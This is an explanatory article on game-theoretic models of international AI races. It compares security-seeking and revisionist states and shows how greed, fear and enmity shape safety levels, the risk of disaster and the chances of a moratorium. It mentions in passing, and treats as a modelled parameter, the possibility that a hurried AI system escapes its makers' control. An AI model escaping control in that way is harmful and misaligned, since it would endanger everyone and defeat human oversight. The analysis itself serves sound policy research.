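# How race models of AI development change when competitors want to overturn the status quo

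## Two reasons to race: fear of losing and desire for gain

An AI race is a competition between companies or states to be the first to build a very capable artificial intelligence, in which each competitor can go faster by taking less care. People who study such races worry that the winner may gain lasting power over everyone else, and that a hurried system may escape its makers' control or cause another disaster that affects everyone. A race model is a simplified mathematical description of the competition. Its author lists the players, their choices and a number for how much each player likes each possible outcome, then works out what the players would do if they acted on those preferences. Researchers use such models to study how much safety competitors will give up to finish first, and whether they could agree to hold back.

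The answers depend partly on why the players are racing. A government that is a *security seeker* wants to keep what it has. It races only because a rival might win, and would be quite content if nobody built the decisive AI. A *revisionist* government wants to change the status quo in its favour, for example by gaining territory or the power to rewrite international rules. It values such gains enough to take risks for them even when nobody threatens it, and would race even if no rival were near. The status quo here means the existing distribution of power and benefits, which continues if nobody builds the decisive AI.

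### The race as a game

The simplest race model has two players and two choices. *Restraint* means holding back or pausing. *Racing* means developing as fast as possible and sacrificing some safety. Each player chooses without knowing the other's choice, so both may hold back, both may race, or either may race alone. Three values describe what a player wants, with the status quo set at 0. V is the value of winning the race safely, L is the value of a rival winning safely, and D is the value of a disaster that harms both sides. The probability that an AI built in a race causes the disaster is p.

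Three invented players show how far motives can differ.

| Player | V | L | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security seeker | 1 | −10 | −20 |
| Revisionist | 20 | −10 | −20 |
| Very fearful security seeker | 1 | −14.75 | −20 |

The security seeker gets little from winning except the knowledge that nobody else has won. The revisionist would suffer as much as the security seeker from a rival's victory or a disaster, but it values its own victory twenty times as much. The very fearful security seeker values winning no more than the ordinary one does, but it dreads a rival's victory more. Its value for that outcome is set at −14.75 so that it matches the revisionist on a measure called *enmity*, which records how bad a rival's win is on a scale where one's own win is 0 and disaster is 1. Enmity is e = (V − L)/(V − D), where V is the value of winning, L the value of a rival's win and D the value of a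 disaster. It is about 0.52 for the ordinary security seeker and 0.75 for the other two, because the revisionist has more to gain from winning and the very fearful security seeker is more afraid of losing.

Calculating payoffs from these values requires a rule about who wins. Suppose that a player who races alone always wins unless disaster strikes, that two racers are equally likely to win, and that the probability of disaster, p, is the same whether one player races or both do. If p is 0.1, a security seeker who races alone can expect 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−20) = −1.1, slightly worse than leaving the world as it is. This rule and the resulting figures are illustrative, not findings from the literature, and published models make other assumptions on each point.

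The last tool is the *equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. A race model predicts equilibria by assuming that each state acts like a single rational person. Kydd's game theory textbook, *International Relations Theory*, calls the assumption of rationality clearly false for states, but says it may be close enough to the truth in some contexts.

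### Greed, fear and three games

Two differences between payoffs do most of the work. *Greed* is the gain from racing while the rival holds back, compared with both holding back. *Fear* is the loss from holding back while the rival races, compared with both racing. If a table shows one player's payoffs, with its own choice in the rows and the rival's in the columns, greed is the step down the left-hand column and fear the step down the right-hand one. For the security seeker with p at 0.1:

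| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −11 |
| Race | −1.1 | −6.05 |

Greed is −1.1, so the security seeker does not want to race against a rival that holds back, but fear is 4.95, so it does want to race against one that races. Two such players are in a *Stag Hunt*, also called a trust dilemma or assurance game. The name comes from a story by Rousseau in which hunters will catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but any one of them can run after a rabbit and leave the others with nothing. The game has two equilibria, one in which both players hold back and one in which both race and are worse off. A player will hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is at least fear divided by the sum of fear and the loss from racing alone, which is 1.1. Here that threshold is 4.95/6.05, or about 82 per cent. For the very fearful security seeker,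 whose greed is the same and whose fear is 7.09, it is about 87 per cent.

The revisionist's table looks different. With p at 0.3:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −13 |
| Race | 8 | −2.5 |

Greed is now positive as well as fear, so each player does better by racing, whatever the other does. Two revisionists are therefore in a *Prisoner's Dilemma*: both will race and get −2.5 each, although both would prefer the 0 of mutual restraint. Trust alone does not help, because a player certain that its rival would hold back would still race. But an agreement with inspections and penalties could leave both sides better off than the race.

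Make racing safer, with p at 0.1, and even that disappears:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −11 |
| Race | 16 | 2.5 |

The revisionist now prefers an open race, with an even chance of winning and a one-in-ten chance of disaster, to the world as it is. When both players have this preference, the game is *Deadlock*. They have no agreement to reach, because they already have the race that both prefer to mutual restraint.

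One revisionist is enough to cause a race. When the security seeker faces the revisionist at p = 0.1, the revisionist races whatever the other state does. The security seeker knows this and races too, because it gets −6.05 by racing and −11 by holding back. An observer would see both states racing and might well conclude that both were greedy or that both were afraid.

Greed and fear in this technical sense describe payoffs, and they do not always match the motives they are named after. At p = 0.02, racing is so safe that even the security seeker's greed turns positive, at 0.58, and two states content with the status quo face a Prisoner's Dilemma. The revisionist has more "fear" than the very fearful security seeker (13.5 against 7.09 at p = 0.1), because a state that holds back while its rival races gives up its own chance at the prize, which the revisionist values highly.

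### How contented states come to compete

The security dilemma is the most influential account of competition driven by fear rather than ambition. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) defines it as a situation in which much of what a state does to make itself safer leaves other states less safe. In Jervis's example, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but German leaders knew that a fleet of that size could also raid any coast and cut off any colony, whatever Britain said about its intentions.

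Jervis used the Stag Hunt to show how cooperation can fail even when every state would like to freeze the status quo. He compared it with the Prisoner's Dilemma, where players have both offensive (greed) and defensive (fear) reasons to defect. He also reprinted a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It considers what happens if only Britain builds a line, if only Russia does and if both do, and favours building. It omits the possibility that neither side builds, which Jervis says strongly biased the analysis. Some AI race models make the same omission, because in them somebody always wins.

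Jervis thought that, of the four outcomes, being exploited (holding back while the other side does not) did the most to drive the dilemma. A hunter who will starve without food today takes the rabbit even if he trusts his companions. States that can survive being cheated can wait and see. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain, protected by the sea, took a relaxed view of upheavals on the Continent, while Austria, surrounded by strong powers, claimed a right to intervene in its neighbours' affairs. Jervis added that losing is less harmful between states with compatible ideologies or a common culture, and more harmful where values differ sharply. In the race model, hostile ideologies lower L and can produce the very fearful security seeker even when no one wants conquest.

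### Bringing ambition back in

Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, complained that contemporary realists, who explain world politics mainly by power, viewed the world "solely through the lens of a satisfied, status-quo state". His main targets were Kenneth Waltz, who had written that the first concern of states is to maintain their positions in the system, and Stephen Walt, who had found that states usually ally against the most threatening power and seldom join it. Schweller objected that Walt had studied only states under threat, which would naturally act out of fear. This largely left out states that joined the stronger side in the hope of spoils, as Italy did when it declared war on France in 1940.

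Schweller proposed to measure a state's interest by subtracting what it would sacrifice to defend its possessions from what it would sacrifice to gain more, and he named four types of state after animals. Lions will sacrifice a great deal to keep what they have but little to add to it, and they are usually the powers that built the existing order. Lambs will sacrifice little for either. Jackals will sacrifice a lot to defend what they have and even more to extend it, so they are dissatisfied but cautious, and tend to follow a stronger state and take what it leaves. Wolves value what they covet far more than what they possess and will risk their own survival to get it. Hitler expressed this attitude when he told his commanders in August 1939, "We have nothing to lose; we have everything to gain."

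Jackals are revisionists with limited aims, and wolves are revisionists with unlimited ones. This difference matters at least as much as the one between revisionists and other states. A concession can satisfy a jackal, and in Schweller's cases the leading aggressor typically provided one, either a sphere of influence or part of another state's territory. A wolf would accept the same concession and still want more. In a race, a revisionist has limited aims if some settlement short of victory would give it most of V.

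The revisionist with V = 20, L = −10 and D = −20 is closer to a jackal than to a wolf, because it still has plenty to lose. A wolf's L and D would both be close to 0. With V = 20, L = −1 and D = −2, a wolf that raced alone would gain even with an 80 per cent chance of disaster (0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 2 = 2.4). The argument that a dangerous technology will frighten everyone into caution depends on no such player competing.

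Schweller's scheme depends on classifying states as "status quo" or "revisionist", terms he concedes are nebulous and hard to apply. Japan is a difficult case. Jervis explains its drive into China and Southeast Asia partly by its need to secure supplies in wartime, a security motive that would have disappeared if an international authority could have guaranteed access. Schweller classes Japan as a jackal that joined the Axis in 1940 because it wanted the French and Dutch colonies that German victories had left exposed. Both explanations may be right, and it is hard to tell conquest for oil from conquest for empire while it is happening.

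Charles Glaser's *Rational Theory of International Politics* builds on the distinction between security-seeking and "greedy" states and covers both in a single theory. According to his own summary for GW Research (2011), a state choosing a strategy should consider its motives, its material position (both its power and how easy defence is), and what it knows about its adversary's motives. A security seeker may compete fiercely with another security seeker if it mistakes its rival for a greedy one. In Glaser's account, much of the Cold War dispute between American hawks and doves was about Soviet motives. Hawks thought the Soviet Union was highly revisionist, while doves thought it was mainly insecure.

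A state's motive matters in practice because greed and insecurity call for opposite responses. *Fear Factor* (Glaser 2024) describes the standard prescription for a greedy state as deterrence through military advantages and displays of resolve. The same measures may convince an insecure state that its worst suspicions are correct.

Rosato, in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, argues that great powers always face the security dilemma and that it almost always causes them to compete. If he is right, a world of security seekers would look much like a world of revisionists, and knowing which states are greedy would do little to predict which ones race. Glaser disagrees, and expects security seekers to show a good deal of restraint where defence is easy and motives are reasonably clear. Even if Rosato is right, an agreement could achieve more between security seekers, because reliable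 inspection gives two frightened states what they want, while two states in Deadlock would have no use for it.

### Three things that pass for revisionism

The word "revisionist" covers at least three conditions, which change a player's values in different ways. The simplest is a large prize, which raises V and changes nothing else. The invented revisionist is an example.

A second kind of state expects no special benefit from winning but places little value on the status quo, perhaps because it finds its position humiliating or expects to decline. Since V, L and D are all measured from the status quo, a less valuable status quo raises all three by the same amount. A disaster would still be bad, but the state would have less to lose from it. Enmity does not change, because it depends only on the differences between V, L and D.

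The third condition is pleasure in a rival's loss. It makes winning better, because the rival loses, and losing worse, because the rival wins. It also makes a shared disaster easier to accept, because the disaster ruins the rival too.

The table below shows the result of applying each change to the security seeker, with p at 0.1. In the last row, each point lost by an ordinary security-seeking rival counts as a quarter of a point gained.

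| Security seeker with | V | L | D | Greed | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | −10 | −20 | −1.1 | 4.95 |
| A large prize | 20 | −10 | −20 | 16 | 13.5 |
| A status quo worth 5 points less | 6 | −5 | −15 | 3.9 | 4.95 |
| Some pleasure in the rival's loss | 3.5 | −10.25 | −15 | 1.65 | 6.19 |

All three changes make greed positive, so the player is no longer in a Stag Hunt, but they call for different responses. A state that dislikes the present order may want a better place in it, which others could offer without involving AI. If a state enjoys its rival's losses, the rival is in the worst position to offer it a deal, because the state counts any benefit to the rival against the deal. Public debate seldom separates the three. A government that denounces the existing order, plans to profit from AI and detests its main competitor may be revisionist in every sense or in only one.

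### What arguments about AI assume

Some of the best-known writing on an AI race explicitly attributes the race to fear. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) says that those who want the United States to race for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability at nearly every mental task, want to do so to forestall adversaries and "not out of a pursuit of expansion or hegemony". It adopts the same assumption for its own analysis. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) likewise says that competition between states comes from the need to safeguard national interests, not a desire for dominance.

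Both works also contain passages that fit the assumption less well. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, calling for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", and they think such talk gives China and Russia clear reason to worry. Hendrycks and colleagues write that governments see AI as a means to military dominance. These passages don't prove that anyone is a revisionist, because a security seeker can also want superiority as insurance. A rival can therefore infer little about the motive from the stated goal, but still has to respond to the goal.

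Formal models are usually less explicit than verbal arguments about why competitors race. A modeller can assign a high value to winning and a low one to losing without saying whether ambition or fear produced them, because the mathematics is the same either way. This makes the models more general, since nothing in them rules out a revisionist, but it also means that modellers have rarely asked what one would do. No published AI race model appears to have been built around a revisionist, so anyone who wants the answer must put a revisionist's values into models designed for other questions.

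## Models in which somebody always wins: how motive affects safety

The most influential formal model of an AI race leaves out the status quo. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) assumes that several teams are competing to build the first very powerful AI and that one of them will finish. It examines how much care the teams would take, not whether they would race. The paper began as a technical report of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and appeared in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016. Several later models keep its basic design.

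### Trading safety for speed

Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. A team with a capability of 0.3 and a safety level of 0.2 therefore beats a more capable team with a capability of 0.4 and a safety level of 0.5. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever safety levels the losers chose.

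Each team's capability is random, with every value between 0 and a maximum, μ, equally likely. When μ is high, the outcome depends mainly on capability, and a team gains little by cutting corners on safety. When μ is 0.5, even the least capable team can match the most capable one by setting its safety level 0.5 lower. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity.

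Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, because the winner's AI works with probability s and the team then gets 1 instead of 1 − e. The expected gain from the cut is therefore εse/μ. But with n teams, the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut makes disaster more likely by ε, so the expected loss is ε/n. The gain and loss are equal at the equilibrium, s = μ/(ne), where the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(ne). If μ is at least ne, all the teams take full precautions. Otherwise, adding teams or increasing enmity reduces safety.

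### What enmity is made of

The values 1, 0 and 1 − e are a rescaled version of V, D and L. Subtracting D from all three and dividing by V − D turns a win into 1, a disaster into 0 and a rival's win into (L − D)/(V − D). Setting this last value equal to 1 − e gives e = (V − L)/(V − D). Armstrong and colleagues treat enmity as a single number and do not break it down, so this formula and the figures for the invented players are derived from their model rather than reported by them.

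The numerator, V − L, is the gap between winning and losing. It combines what a team hopes to gain with what it fears suffering, and the model does not distinguish between them after that. With two teams, no information and μ at 0.5, two ordinary security seekers, with e at 0.52, choose a safety level of 0.48 and run a 52 per cent risk of disaster. Under the same conditions, two revisionists, with e at 0.75, choose 0.33 and run a 67 per cent risk. Two very fearful security seekers also have an e of 0.75, so they choose the same safety level as the revisionists and run the same risk.

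Fear has to increase much less than greed to do this damage. The revisionist's V is 19 points higher than the security seeker's, while the very fearful player's L is only 4.75 points lower. A larger prize increases the fraction's denominator as well as its numerator, because a disaster would deprive the team of a more valuable victory.

This model treats some revisionists the same as contented states. Nobody can keep the status quo, so disliking it does not change a state's enmity, e. Two states that merely feel humiliated by the status quo therefore run the same 52 per cent risk as two contented ones. Enjoying a rival's losses does change enmity, giving an e of 0.74 in the earlier example. So does having little to lose, which gives the wolf an e of 0.95 and implies a 74 per cent risk when two such wolves race each other.

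Armstrong and colleagues gave every team the same enmity, but their method also works for a mixed pair. When one security seeker races one revisionist, the security seeker's safety level falls from 0.48 to 0.43 and the revisionist's rises from 0.33 to 0.40. The revisionist wins 55 per cent of the time, and the risk of disaster is 59 per cent. The two safety levels move closer together because losing to a careful rival is less dangerous than losing to a careless one. They end up so close that measuring both sides' precautions would reveal little about which player is the revisionist.

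### When teams know where they stand

The paper's best-known finding is that information can make a race more dangerous. If each team knows its own capability, x, but not the others', a weak team must take risks to have a chance of winning. Each team's safety level is x/(ne − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so stronger teams take more care. The strongest team still wins, so the danger comes from races in which all the teams happen to be weak.

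If every team's capability is public, the leader's choice of safety level depends on the gap Δ between its capability and the runner-up's. If the leader chooses safety level s, the runner-up can win by accepting a safety level of s − Δ. Winning that way gives the runner-up a payoff of s − Δ, while letting the leader finish gives it (1 − e)s. These payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e, so the leader chooses that level, or full safety if its lead is at least e.

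| What teams know | Winner's safety level | Probability of disaster | Two teams, e = 0.52 | Two teams, e = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | μ/(ne) | 1 − μ/(ne) | 52% | 67% |
| Their own capability | x/(ne − e + 1) | 1 − nμ/((n + 1)(ne − e + 1)) | 78% | 81% |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/e | 1 − μ/((n + 1)e) | 68% | 78% |

The percentages are for μ = 0.5. When teams know nothing, the table's formula for disaster holds while μ is below ne, and above that the risk is zero. When they know their own capability, the formula holds while μ is below ne − e + 1, and above that the risk is (ne − e + 1)^n/((n + 1)μ^n). When everything is public, the formula holds while μ is below e, and above that it gains an extra term, (μ − e)^(n + 1)/((n + 1)eμ^n).

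Ignorance is safest in every row and column, but public knowledge is not always the most dangerous. When μ and e are both low, it can be safer than private knowledge, as it is here. Motive changes the size of these effects. Moving from private to public knowledge lowers the risk by ten percentage points for the security seekers but by only three for the other two pairs, who will still take large risks if they find themselves close together.

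### Enmity above 1

A team with an enmity of 1 does not care whether its rival succeeds or a disaster happens. With an enmity above 1, it would prefer the disaster. Armstrong and colleagues mention this possibility but set it aside, even though it is the only case in which ambition and fear have different effects.

Enmity (e) is above 1 exactly when L is lower than D, whatever the value of V. A revisionist with V at 1,000 instead of 20 still has an e of only 0.99. In the example with two teams, no information and μ at 0.5, a larger prize alone cannot raise the risk of disaster above 75 per cent. A security seeker that valued a rival's win at −25 and a disaster at −20 would have an e of 1.24, and two of them would run an 80 per cent risk. If these two also valued winning more, their enmity would fall towards 1, so the most reckless player in the model is one that fears a rival's win more than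 a disaster and has little to gain from winning.

Under public information, a laggard with e above 1 would abandon every precaution and accept certain disaster rather than let the leader finish safely. The laggard cannot cut its safety below zero, so the formula Δ/e no longer applies, and the leader can maintain a safety level equal to its lead without being overtaken.

Opinions differ on whether real governments think this way. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) presents a model that treats defeat and catastrophe as equally bad, but acknowledges that this is probably unrealistic, since states would likely prefer conquest by humans to destruction by AIs. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, published by 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice on global problems, suggests that a truly perpetual dystopia could be as bad as extinction or worse.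 A government that believed a rival's victory would lead to such a dystopia could act on that belief even if it were wrong.

### A pause that still ends with a winner

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, wanted to know when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interests. Their two states choose between pausing, which is perfectly safe, and racing, which carries a 15 per cent risk of losing control, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. Winning safely is worth 1, losing safely 1 − W and a catastrophe −C. W is the winner's advantage, between 0 and 1, and C is the cost of uncontrolled AI, which can be as large as one likes. A state's expected payoff is

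P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [s′(1 − W) − (1 − s′)C],

where s is its own safety level and s′ its rival's. Both are 1 for a pause and 0.85 for racing.

The more capable state usually wins, but luck plays a part, and the size of that part is σ. Racing against a state that has paused multiplies the odds of winning by exp(b), where b = (1 − s)/σ with s at the racing level of 0.85. Let q be the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. Roussel and colleagues show that a state will then pause alongside a rival that pauses if

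C ≥ Wq(1 − exp(−b))/(1 − s) − 1,

and will pause even while its rival races if

C ≥ sWq(exp(b) − 1)/(1 − s) − 1.

Both conditions can be rewritten in terms of enmity. With V = 1, L = 1 − W and D = −C, e = W/(1 + C). Adding 1 to both sides of each condition and rearranging gives an upper limit on e, so the state's preferences matter only through e. A state with W = 0.75 and C = 0 acts exactly like one with W = 1 and C = 1/3. Roussel and colleagues do not make this reduction. A value of C above 1 only means an e below 0.5, which the older scale already covered, though they present this possibility as a departure from Armstrong and colleagues.

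When σ is 0.2, these are the highest values of e at which a state will pause. The leader in the table would win 73 per cent of races where both sides made the same choice.

| Position | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Level with its rival | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| Leader | 1.06 | 0.59 |
| Laggard | 0.39 | 0.22 |

The invented players fall into three of the four "worlds" that Roussel and colleagues describe. Two level security seekers, with e at 0.52, are in *Trust*, the Stag Hunt. Two level revisionists are in *Preemption*, where both race, as are two very fearful security seekers. If one security seeker leads the other by the margin in the table, they are in *Subversion*, where the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. None of these players has low enough enmity for the fourth world, *Safe Harmony*, where each side pauses whatever the other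 does. Two level security seekers would reach it if they thought a disaster would be twice as bad, which would lower their e to 0.27.

One player above the ceiling is enough to prevent a pause. If a level security seeker faces a revisionist, the revisionist races regardless, and the security seeker follows because 0.52 is above 0.32. When luck matters less in the race (σ = 0.1), the ceilings for level states drop to 0.39 and 0.10, and all three invented players race.

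In the simple game with a status quo, the very fearful security seeker was in a Stag Hunt and would have held back beside a trustworthy rival. Here it races, just as the revisionist does, because a pause in this model does not stop anyone from winning. When both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, safely, and a state that is level with its rival has an even chance of losing. A mutual pause is worth 5 to the revisionist, −4.5 to the ordinary security seeker and −6.9 to the very fearful one, compared with 0 for the status quo. The model's moratorium is therefore an agreement to compete carefully, and it appeals most to the revisionist, who would be the least attracted to a ban that left nobody with superintelligence.

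### Luck, and when to reveal capabilities

In the original model the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) instead models a contest between two states whose *decisiveness*, m, can vary. At m = 0 the winner is random. As m rises, a small lead in performance counts for more, until the higher score wins for certain, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Decisiveness is the inverse of σ in the moratorium model, so the σ of 0.2 used above corresponds to m = 5.

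Luck makes states more careful, because cutting corners buys less. Applying the formula of Emery-Xu and colleagues for states with no information, again with μ at 0.5, gives these risks of disaster:

| Decisiveness | Two security seekers (e = 0.52) | Two revisionists, or two very fearful (e = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| m = 5 | 6% | 34% |
| m = 10 | 34% | 54% |
| Higher score always wins | 52% | 67% |

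Motive therefore has the largest proportional effect on the risk of disaster when the outcome is uncertain. The more ambitious or frightened pair is more than five times as likely to cause a disaster at m = 5, but only about 1.3 times as likely when luck has no effect.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, found a similar pattern in a model of three companies that choose how fast to develop. One of them always wins a prize worth three times the value of its existing business, the losers keep their businesses, and a catastrophe destroys everything. These payoffs imply an e of 0.75, although Gan does not use the concept. The probability of catastrophe is 75 per cent in the basic version, 49 per cent if the contest is half as decisive and 81 per cent if it is twice as decisive. Gan took the 75 per cent from a published scenario as an assumption, so only the direction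 and rough size of the change are informative. Because losers keep their businesses, the companies race only for gain, and the race is dangerous even though none of them fears conquest.

Decisiveness also affects whether states should reveal their capabilities. Emery-Xu and colleagues proved that knowing nothing is always at least as safe as knowing one's own capability, but either private or public knowledge can be the safer of the two. In their main example, with high enmity (0.9) and μ at 1.44, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when m is above 6 and safer below that. When capabilities are public, the dangerous races are between close rivals, and a close leader quickly becomes more careful as luck begins to matter. When capabilities are private, the danger comes from states that believe they are weak, and a little luck does not change their minds. In a plain-language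 summary, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager conclude that revealing capabilities is better unless the race is highly decisive.

In the historical examples, better information about a rival could either calm a race or speed it up. In 1957 the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and America rushed to catch up. By 1961, when officials learned that the estimates were wrong, the United States had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Better information would have calmed that race. The public launch of Sputnik sped up the race because Americans learned from it that they were narrowly behind, and they launched their own satellite within months. These cases illustrate the theory but don't test it, because nobody has measured how much safety either side gave up.

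Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, make a stronger case for openness. They point out that players in the model of Armstrong and colleagues decide only once. In their own model, two firms can change speed at any time, and a firm that can hide its progress has more to gain by abandoning mutual restraint, because it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Players who move repeatedly can therefore use information to monitor each other, whereas information can only tempt or discourage a player who moves once.

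Emery-Xu and colleagues say enmity can arise because states are already rivals, as America and Nazi Germany were in the race for the atomic bomb, or because the technology is so powerful that losing would be very harmful. Both are mainly reasons to fear a rival's victory. But the paper defines enmity as the opportunity cost of that victory, which includes any gains the loser misses out on, so the same value could also describe a state that wanted the bomb for conquest.

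They also let states differ in how much they mind a disaster, and suggest that autocracies may mind less, because democracies take more care to avoid casualties in war. Whether or not that is true of AI, the more careful state lowers its own standards when it faces a less careful one, much as in the mixed race between a security seeker and a revisionist. The risk of disaster rises if the loser's experiments can cause one too. If they count as much as the winner's, then with no luck and no information, the formula of Emery-Xu and colleagues raises the risk from 52 to 65 per cent for two security seekers, and from 67 to 79 per cent for the other two pairs. Each state now gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions, so it takes fewer.

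### When the size of the disaster stops mattering

In all but one of these models, a worse disaster makes players more careful. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it may not. Two states are ready to deploy a very powerful AI, and each decides whether to go first. Deployment costs I and succeeds with probability π. If it succeeds, the state that went first gets a prize and the other gets little or nothing. If it fails, both suffer the same disaster.

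Ruin is equally likely and equally bad whichever state deploys, so it reduces the payoffs for leading and following equally and doesn't affect the choice between them. If the follower gets nothing, a state prefers to lead whenever the prize is worth more than I/π. If I = 1, π = 0.7 and ruin means a loss of 20, a state will deploy for any prize above 1.4, although deployment has a positive expected payoff only if the prize is above 10. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region". If the loss from ruin is 40 instead, the prize must be above 18.6 for the expected payoff to be positive, but states still deploy for any prize above 1.4.

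The result depends on what happens to a state that waits. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team that takes less care adds to the danger, so a worse disaster gives it a reason to slow down. In Tan's model, if a state waits, its rival simply deploys at the same moment with the same risk. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state that does not strike keeps the peace, so the threshold for striking rises with the damage a war would do. He also distinguishes his race from the one in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, where the players can still decide not to begin. The states in Tan's model are therefore reckless more because they have no status quo to preserve than because the danger is large.

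Greed and fear are again indistinguishable, because only the gap between leading and following matters. Tan identifies another motive that is neither greed nor fear in the usual sense. A state that thinks its rival is less competent at safety has an extra reason to go first, equal to the loss from ruin multiplied by the difference in their chances of success. This "saviour premium" grows with the danger, so a state that wants nothing for itself and worries most about disaster may deploy first.

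### The same behaviour with different remedies

A researcher could work out two identical teams' enmity from the conditions of their race and how much safety they chose, but no amount of such evidence would show whether greed or fear had produced it. This does not matter for predicting safety while motives stay the same, but it is a serious gap for anyone trying to change the teams' behaviour, because V, L and D depend on different things.

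The table starts from the original model, with two identical teams, no information and μ at 0.5, and makes one change at a time. It lists the resulting risks of disaster. No published paper makes this comparison.

| Change | Security seekers | Revisionists | Very fearful security seekers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 67% | 67% |
| Winning is worth half as much | 51% | 62.5% | 66% |
| A rival's win is 5 points less bad | 12.5% | 60% | 51% |
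| A disaster is twice as bad | 7% | 50% | 35% |

The revisionists and the very fearful pair start out identical but respond differently to the same measures. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing technology and merging projects, which they summarize as "Friendly teams make friendly AIs." These steps mostly make a rival's victory easier to bear, and they improve safety more than twice as much for the fearful pair as for the revisionists. Reducing the prize helps a little with revisionists and hardly at all with anyone else.

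Warnings about the danger affect every competitor, but they affect ambitious ones least. Roussel and colleagues cite opinion polls, statements by experts and the creation of government safety institutes as signs that people think losing control would be worse than they used to, and infer that a moratorium may be closer than people think. In their model with level states and σ at 0.2, two very fearful security seekers could sustain a pause once they valued a disaster at about −27 instead of −20, while two revisionists would have to value it at about −33. Evidence of alarm among researchers or the American public does not show that an ambitious government has become that frightened.

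Every player in this race would be better off if nobody built the AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives a team's expected payoff in Armstrong and colleagues' model, and converting it back to the original values gives −11.7 for each revisionist, −12.6 for each ordinary security seeker and −15.6 for each very fearful one. These models don't let players choose an outcome in which nobody builds the AI. If they did, a revisionist might still want to build it alone, while a security seeker might be content without it.

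## Models in which nobody has to build the AI: when restraint stops being stable

Ambition and fear of losing no longer have the same effect once a model allows both states to hold back and preserve the status quo. The more a state fears losing, the more it must trust its rival before it will hold back, but a sufficiently ambitious state won't hold back however much it trusts its rival.

*The Manhattan Trap*, by Katzke and Futerman, argues that the assumptions behind racing to build superintelligence are reasons not to race. The case for the United States racing depends on the belief that the first state with superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage. But a rival might go to war to prevent this, and a system able to defeat any army would be a catastrophe if it escaped control. If it stayed under control, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over their fellow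 citizens as over foreign armies. The paper treats these dangers as successive barriers to winning, and concludes that informed and rational states would prefer not to start racing.

The result is a trust dilemma, or Stag Hunt. In Katzke and Futerman's illustrative table, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The printed table matches their text only if the column player's payoff comes first in each cell.) Racing instead of holding back therefore loses a state 8 if the other holds back (greed of −8) and gains it 1 if the other races (fear of 1). A state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too.

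These payoffs depend on the assumption that states seek survival and not expansion. In one example, the United States is 90 per cent sure that it could control a superintelligence, and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. Katzke and Futerman count subjection to China as no better than human extinction. The United States builds because a 10 per cent chance of the worst outcome is better than a 20 per cent chance. Winning brings it nothing except safety from that outcome, so V is 0 and L equals D. A state with these values loses by racing alone, however small the risk of disaster, so Katzke and Futerman do not need to estimate that risk. They would need to estimate it if the state also wanted something from victory.

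The example also conflicts with their claim that no state would build superintelligence if it could trust others "to even a limited extent". America is 80 per cent sure that China will not build it, but builds it anyway, because it would have to be at least 90 per cent sure to hold back.

### The boundary for restraint

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Papenhausen 2026) assigns numerical values to the prize. Vaughn Papenhausen teaches philosophy and published the model on LessWrong, an online forum. The rules match those of the simple game with a status quo, except that the winner's gain equals the loser's loss, so L = −V. Without the restriction that L = −V, the results also apply to the three invented players.

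Suppose that the rival holds back. A state gets 0 by holding back too and (1 − p)V + pD by racing. Since D is negative, holding back is at least as good when (1 − p)V ≤ p|D|, which is the same as

p ≥ V/(V + |D|).

If the rival races, holding back gives (1 − p)L + pD and racing gives (1 − p)(V + L)/2 + pD. The gain from racing, called fear, is (1 − p)(V − L)/2. It is positive for any state that would rather win than lose, unless disaster is certain. Mutual racing is therefore always an equilibrium. Mutual restraint is also an equilibrium, but only when p is at or above the boundary for both players.

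Only the size of the prize relative to the disaster can turn a Stag Hunt into a Prisoner's Dilemma. As Papenhausen points out, fear of losing can never do so, because the boundary between the two games does not depend on L. That boundary is 1/21, or 4.8 per cent, for both the ordinary and the very fearful security seeker, and 20/40, or 50 per cent, for the revisionist.

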